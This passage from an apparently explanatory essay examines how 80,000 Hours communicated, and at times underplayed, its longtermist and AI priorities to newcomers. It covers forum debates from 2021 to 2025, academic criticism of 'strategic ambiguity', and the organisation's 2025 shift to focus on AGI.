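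Part of the difficulty was deciding whose view to disclose. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours listed as a mistake that its web team had put off settling what counted as a "house" view rather than an article author's opinion, and how to tell readers which was which. Staff opinions had become more varied as the team grew. This was a real problem for individual articles, but it hardly excuses vagueness about the organisation's own top priority.

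### The missing admission

On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours does not admit to having posed as cause-neutral while hiding a longtermist focus. Todd expressed regret in a forum comment that the organisation had sometimes seemed a more general source of advice than it was, but the page has no entry about this.

In October 2022, Arden Koehler, who by then worked at 80,000 Hours, asked forum members how the organisation had influenced the direction of the community. One replied that it had made causes other than longtermist ones a lower priority, that this did not necessarily reflect the community's views, and that people interested in global health or animals had probably felt devalued and become less engaged. Another objected that the site ranked animal welfare below nanotechnology. Koehler answered that it would be an important harm if people had left the community, or done less valuable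 work, as a result. These few comments, made in response to a deliberately informal request, could not establish how many people had left. But the mistakes page's entries for 2021 and 2022 do not mention this possible harm, although they include a failed accounting tool and faulty instructions for claiming a free book.

80,000 Hours stopped updating its mistakes page in early 2023 and directed readers to its organisational reviews instead. The review covering 2023 to mid-2025 was a poor substitute for a record of errors. 80,000 Hours (2025) described it as a minimal version, limited to backward-looking updates, and warned that its brevity made it "more positively framed than it otherwise would be".

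The Centre for Effective Altruism was much blunter about a similar fault. Under the heading "Representation of EA cause areas", it wrote that it had at times presented projects as broadly EA when they over-represented views or causes that it favoured. Its 2018 edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook* gave far more attention to AI risk than to any other cause and included little about why many people in the movement put global health or animals first. The book was presented as the movement's thinking but reflected the views of some of the Centre's staff. The Centre concluded that it should have either changed the content or made clear whose views the book contained.

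The Centre's fault was arguably worse, because a book called the *Effective Altruism Handbook* claims to represent a movement, unlike 80,000 Hours' career guide. But 80,000 Hours could equally have taken the Centre's second option of saying plainly whose views the reader is getting.

The Centre's admission also weakens a possible defence of 80,000 Hours, that newcomers could get a more balanced view of the movement elsewhere. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on the home page of EffectiveAltruism.org, the movement's main introductory site, covered several longtermist causes but not global poverty, then the most popular cause among the movement's members.

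## How framing and content changed from 2021 to 2026

In April 2021, 80,000 Hours released a podcast feed called *Effective Altruism: An Introduction*. It contained ten episodes from the organisation's existing show, with new openings and closings for people who did not know where to start. None of the ten dealt mainly with global development or animal welfare. This time the staff stated their slant at the outset, telling the EA Forum in *Launching a new resource* (80,000 Hours, 2021) that the selection, like the organisation, leaned towards longtermism, and the argument that followed was mostly about the feed's name.

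### The podcast series of 2021

Brian Tan, a forum member who broadly agreed with longtermism, objected the next day that a feed with this name should not focus so heavily on longtermism. Tan suggested calling it an introduction to "Effective Altruism & Longtermism", or adding one episode on animals and one on global health. Tan feared that listeners who were not drawn to longtermism would otherwise conclude that effective altruism had no place for them.

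Rob Wiblin and the podcast's producer, Keiran Harris, had already explained that they chose episodes to convey a way of thinking rather than to cover causes. They said they had also left out a dedicated episode on biosecurity, and that the first interview, with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, touched on both global health and animals. Gregory Lewis, another longtermist, found this explanation hard to believe. He pointed out that Karnofsky's interview also covered AI and the long-term future, yet each of those had its own episode as well. He was right about the episodes, which suggests that the staff's ranking of causes shaped the list more than they said.

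Ryan Carey defended the slant itself, arguing that a movement that exists to work on the biggest problems should follow reason, evidence and expertise, and that many of its most experienced people had moved towards longtermism. Carey compared including a cause because members liked it to funding guide dogs because donors like them. A user called AnonymousEAForumAccount answered that, unlike people who give to guide dogs, those asking for global health were trying to do the most good and had reached a different answer from different assumptions. AnonymousEAForumAccount also asked which experts would leave poverty and animals out of an introduction, and what harm there would be in calling a longtermist series longtermist.

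Carey replied that experts should decide the priorities but not the messaging, and that an introduction should present those priorities authentically. There was less disagreement about the name, since Carey already wanted the whole movement to change its name. Carey's argument is a reasonable case for making a longtermist series, but it gives no reason to call that series an introduction to effective altruism.

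In the same thread, Wiblin pointed out that the opening episode told listeners about the longtermist slant and directed them to interviews on development, climate change and farmed animals. Neel Nanda was glad of this but raised a new doubt about whether newcomers would remember it. Nanda imagined someone who hears about the feed from a friend, listens without much attention, forgets the first episode and concludes that EA only cares about strange, abstract things. Nanda suggested repeating the point at the end, when listeners would have more context.

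The same episode cited a 2019 survey in which 22% of the movement rated global poverty a top priority and 11% rated AI one. Neil Dullaghan, who had written up the survey, explained that people could give several causes that rating. When they had to pick one of five causes, 32% picked global poverty, and they would have found no episode on it.

Michael Plant thought 80,000 Hours should behave more like a public broadcaster, because 17% of respondents to the movement's survey had first heard of EA through it. Aaron Gertler disagreed, saying it was enough for projects with different focuses to balance one another, as Giving What We Can presented EA mostly through global poverty. That works for people who come across several projects, but Tan noted that few other introductions could match the reach of 80,000 Hours.

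80,000 Hours changed the content in response to the criticism but kept the name. It replaced two of the ten episodes with Alexander Berger on global health and wellbeing and Ajeya Cotra on dividing resources between worldviews. It also launched a companion feed, *Effective Altruism: Ten Global Problems*, with episodes on global poverty, factory farming and wild animal suffering as well as AI, pandemics and other problems. Keiran and Rob, as they signed themselves, wrote that they had "always planned" at least two feeds. In the first announcement, they had said only that they might make more if things went well. A day later, they said that they had already planned a second collection and that the criticism was a reason to make it sooner.

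### Calling itself cause-neutral

By this time 80,000 Hours was fairly open about longtermism, but less so about AI. The 2021 announcement and the organisation's undated description of its work both named longtermism but not AI. By July 2022, staff thought they had probably been underplaying AI.

In 2023 Arden Koehler, who ran the website, described on the forum how the organisation saw its relationship with EA. It considered itself part of the community, but its aim was to help people have careers with a large social impact, which it could pursue even if the community did not exist. It followed its own best guesses where they differed from the community's. Koehler said this made its priorities more longtermist than they would be if it tried to represent the community.

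This directly answered the worry that newcomers mistake 80,000 Hours' views for those of the whole movement, but most of them were unlikely to see it. Koehler put the website's target audience at about 100,000 people, roughly ten times the size of the movement, and only a minority of them would have been reading the movement's forum.

The following year Koehler said the organisation was cause-neutral because it prioritised existential risk as the problem it thought most pressing, and could change its mind. A critic agreed that individual staff were cause-neutral, but not that the organisation was. The critic expected that a staff member who came to think AI less important would leave, and that 80,000 Hours would carry on as before. The critic also expected it to hire people who already agreed with its priorities.

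Both used "cause-neutral" to describe a method of choosing causes, and the critic had found a real weakness in the claim. An organisation can choose a cause impartially and then recruit so many people who agree with the choice that it can hardly reverse it. Koehler, replying in a personal capacity, said it was a good question whether 80,000 Hours could in practice demote AI if it found good reasons to. The rankings did change slightly. A forum user called zdgroff noted in 2025 that the site had recently given more prominence to factory farming and war between great powers. But these changes didn't test whether AI could lose the top position, and neither did the next big decision, which moved the organisation further towards AI.

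### Was the ambiguity deliberate?

Most of the critics so far belonged to the effective altruism movement and assumed that 80,000 Hours had been careless or too narrow. Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, instead saw its behaviour as strategic. For *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she observed the movement online for four years and then analysed 4,836 documents from its forums, websites and other public material.

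According to this argument, several of the movement's founders were already working on existential risk when it began. For example, Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can, was collaborating with the philosopher Nick Bostrom by 2004. In public, though, the founders presented EA as an effort to end global poverty through effective giving. Phrases such as "doing good" and "helping others" covered both projects, so the good reputation of the poverty work could attract people, some of whom the movement then recruited to work on existential risk. On this account, the focus on AI was "hidden in plain sight".

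Gleiberman's examples adequately show that the interest in existential risk was old and that much of the publicity was about poverty, but they show less about 80,000 Hours. Gleiberman cites a 2011 forum post as evidence that existential risk was part of the organisation's mission from the start, and notes that AI had topped its published list of problems since 2016. 80,000 Hours would be unlikely to publish a ranked list of its priorities if it were trying to hide them. The list is consistent with the milder view that the information was public but newcomers did not come across it.

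Ambiguity can also arise without anyone planning it. People who want to do the most good will support malaria nets under one set of assumptions and AI safety under another, but they will describe their aim in the same words. Gleiberman has "no doubt" that people in the movement sincerely believe they are doing good, and does not accuse anyone of bad faith about the causes themselves.

In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (Techdirt, 2024), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt draws on Gleiberman's research but goes much further, claiming that the founders planned from the first day to mislead donors and new members. Her most relevant evidence is a 2011 forum exchange about High Impact Careers, the forerunner of 80,000 Hours. A high-school student remarked that the group always talked about "lives saved". A user called utilitymonster, whom Weiss-Blatt identifies as an influential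 figure at Giving What We Can, replied that this was exactly right for the group's public face, and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk).

Someone close to the founders recommended this approach before 80,000 Hours had its name, and critics later complained of the same approach. But this was one person's advice, and the exchange does not show that Todd or MacAskill took it. Todd's recollection of the founding suggests otherwise. If he remembered correctly, the founders did use different messages for different audiences, but they intended 80,000 Hours to be more outspoken than Giving What We Can.

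The article's other evidence about the organisation is weeatquince's 2020 remark about a career coach with a hidden agenda. Weiss-Blatt does not mention that weeatquince later thought the coaching might have been an odd case.

There is little evidence that 80,000 Hours in particular meant to conceal its ranking. Its staff deliberately wrote a broad guide to attract a broad audience, and people around them openly discussed keeping existential risk out of the publicity, but neither fact shows that the staff intended concealment. Even if nobody meant to hide the ranking, that did not help readers who chose a career without knowing it.

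### The strategy of March 2025

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published on its website, gave three reasons: AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier; there was still time to influence how its arrival went, before laws and norms were in place; and 80,000 Hours was in a position to help more people do so.

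Old articles would stay online, but 80,000 Hours would do "little to no investigation" into careers in causes unrelated to AI. It would still cover topics such as pandemics where AI affected them. It called the decision a bet that might not pay off, and still did not think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

80,000 Hours worded the forum version slightly differently to suit its audience. That version asked whether "EA values" were still important and answered yes, while the version on the organisation's own site referred to its "core values" and said that the principles of effective altruism had deeply informed them. Both versions gave readers the same information about AI.

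Two weeks later, the chief executive, Niel Bowerman, gave more detail on the plans, which were tentative, in the comments on the forum post (80,000 Hours, 2025).

| Programme | Before the change | Plan in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | New work on a range of problems | No new work unrelated to AI safety; less promotion for old articles on other topics |
| Podcast | About 40% of episodes on AI over two years | About 80% on AI |
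| One-on-one advice | Preference for people interested in the top problems, especially AI | Little change, but a higher bar for people not mainly interested in AI |
| Job board | Jobs in many causes | Fewer jobs outside AI, with more automated selection in global health, climate and animal welfare |
| Headhunting | Focused on AI | No change |

The personal services barely changed, because they already favoured AI. The large changes were in the articles and podcast, which were what most people saw. Before 2025, someone could have listened to a year of interviews on many subjects and then applied to the advising service, unaware that it gave priority to people interested in AI. The new strategy made this less likely by reducing the variety of the public material.

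### More candid, or more confusing?

Staff presented the change partly as a matter of honesty. Cody Fenwick wrote that they had been struggling with a website that did not fully reflect the urgency they felt about AI, and that they wanted to communicate honestly about it. Jess Binksmith, the chief of staff, hoped that an explicit focus would make the site clearer and more transparent about what they thought most pressing. In saying this, staff also conceded that the site still did not convey their view properly nine years after AI reached the top of the list.

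Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the EA group at the University of Chicago, said that the group asked everyone who finished its introductory course to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours, and presented the service as good for all types of EA careers. The organisers knew how much it favoured AI, and by early 2025 they had agreed that they felt uncomfortable about this. Five years earlier, Todd had tried to correct the impression that 80,000 Hours was a general adviser.

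Birnbaum expected the group to stop sending them. Nick Laing, another commenter, thought referrals had made sense while 80,000 Hours at least seemed open to a range of causes, but that they would now feel like "a bit of a bait and switch". Nanda disagreed, arguing that if the organisation had strong opinions about where its advice led, it was far better to be honest about them than to only appear open.

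A commenter called Jason thought that career advisers first had to choose between helping people pursue their own aims and recruiting them for the work the advisers think matters most. Advisers who help people pursue their own aims can keep quiet about their personal opinions without deceiving anyone, as most therapists do. In Jason's view, 80,000 Hours had never fully been that kind of adviser and was now moving further towards recruiting. If Jason was right, Nanda's demand for candour applies fully to 80,000 Hours.

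Many users had no warning of the announcement. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* (2025), a newcomer called BiologyTranslated thought the change might be justified but wanted advance notice so that other groups could prepare to fill the gap. BiologyTranslated had moved from clinical medicine towards biosecurity after browsing the site's list of problems, and wondered whether later newcomers would find that list as easily. One commenter replied that the announcement was less a pivot than "a codification of what has been long true", and welcomed its bluntness. This reply partly persuaded BiologyTranslated.

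Other critics accepted the new focus but wanted it under another name. Håkon Harnes worried that old pages presenting many causes would confuse people when placed beside a new approach centred on AI. A user called Rockwell asked for a separate AI organisation, so that 80,000 Hours could remain a broad adviser and keep the trust and search rankings it had built over 13 years. Romain Barbe, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, had found effective altruism while looking for ways to do good at work and would have skipped a site about AI careers. Barbe later came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave the largest part of a year's donations to AI. Barbe's experience is some evidence that a broad brand may bring more people to AI safety than a narrow one.

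Staff had considered a second website. Koehler slightly preferred changing the existing one, since a new site would take time to build an audience and the matter was urgent. Fenwick added that 80,000 Hours had no separate part to spin off, because the strategy continued a direction it had followed for years. The organisation planned to keep a brand about high-impact careers that Koehler called "cause-neutral (& cause-opinionated)", although newcomers had not realised that it had opinions about causes.

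Barbe's story is a good argument for the broad brand, but it also follows the path that other people had called a bait and switch. Barbe was happy with where it led, though someone who disagreed with longtermism might not have been. A broad name on an AI-focused organisation is fair to both kinds of reader only if the focus is obvious soon after they arrive.

Harnes also asked what would happen to the organisation's reputation if AI stalled at a level that was impressive but not transformative. Koehler accepted that it might suffer. By December 2026 AI had continued to advance quickly, so the organisation's judgement about timing looks better than it did to sceptics in March 2025. But whether the movement's best-known career adviser should have stopped researching other causes also depends on how well smaller groups such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers can replace it.

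### What a newcomer meets first

In April 2025, Bowerman expected the front page to keep introducing first-time visitors to the general idea of a career with impact, but with AI and its urgency much more prominent. The site would still send them to the career guide, which might bring up AI safety sooner. Staff were also considering a second route for people who already wanted to work on AI.

Koehler later said this was hard to design. The web team wanted visitors to grasp how much AI might change, learn to think in terms of impact, and move into better jobs, and it was not obvious which should come first. Visitors who learned only about AI might take any job with "AI safety" in the title without asking whether it helped. Koehler expected that combining these goals would make the site more complicated and lose some people "who don't want to hear it". The staff were now willing to take that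 risk, which MichaelStJules had raised in 2020.

80,000 Hours already had a book deal for a commercial edition of the career guide and went ahead with it; the edition became Benjamin Todd's 2026 book. It expected the book to widen its reach and encourage people to think about the impact of their careers, and said both would serve its "new, more narrow goals as well". As in 2016, a general guide was bringing readers to an organisation that put AI first, although the organisation had now announced that focus publicly. Fenwick noted that the guide explained the staff's views on AI and also helped readers compare causes for themselves. Someone who buys the book in a shop may never have seen the website, so the book itself has to explain the focus on AI, preferably before readers use it to plan their careers.
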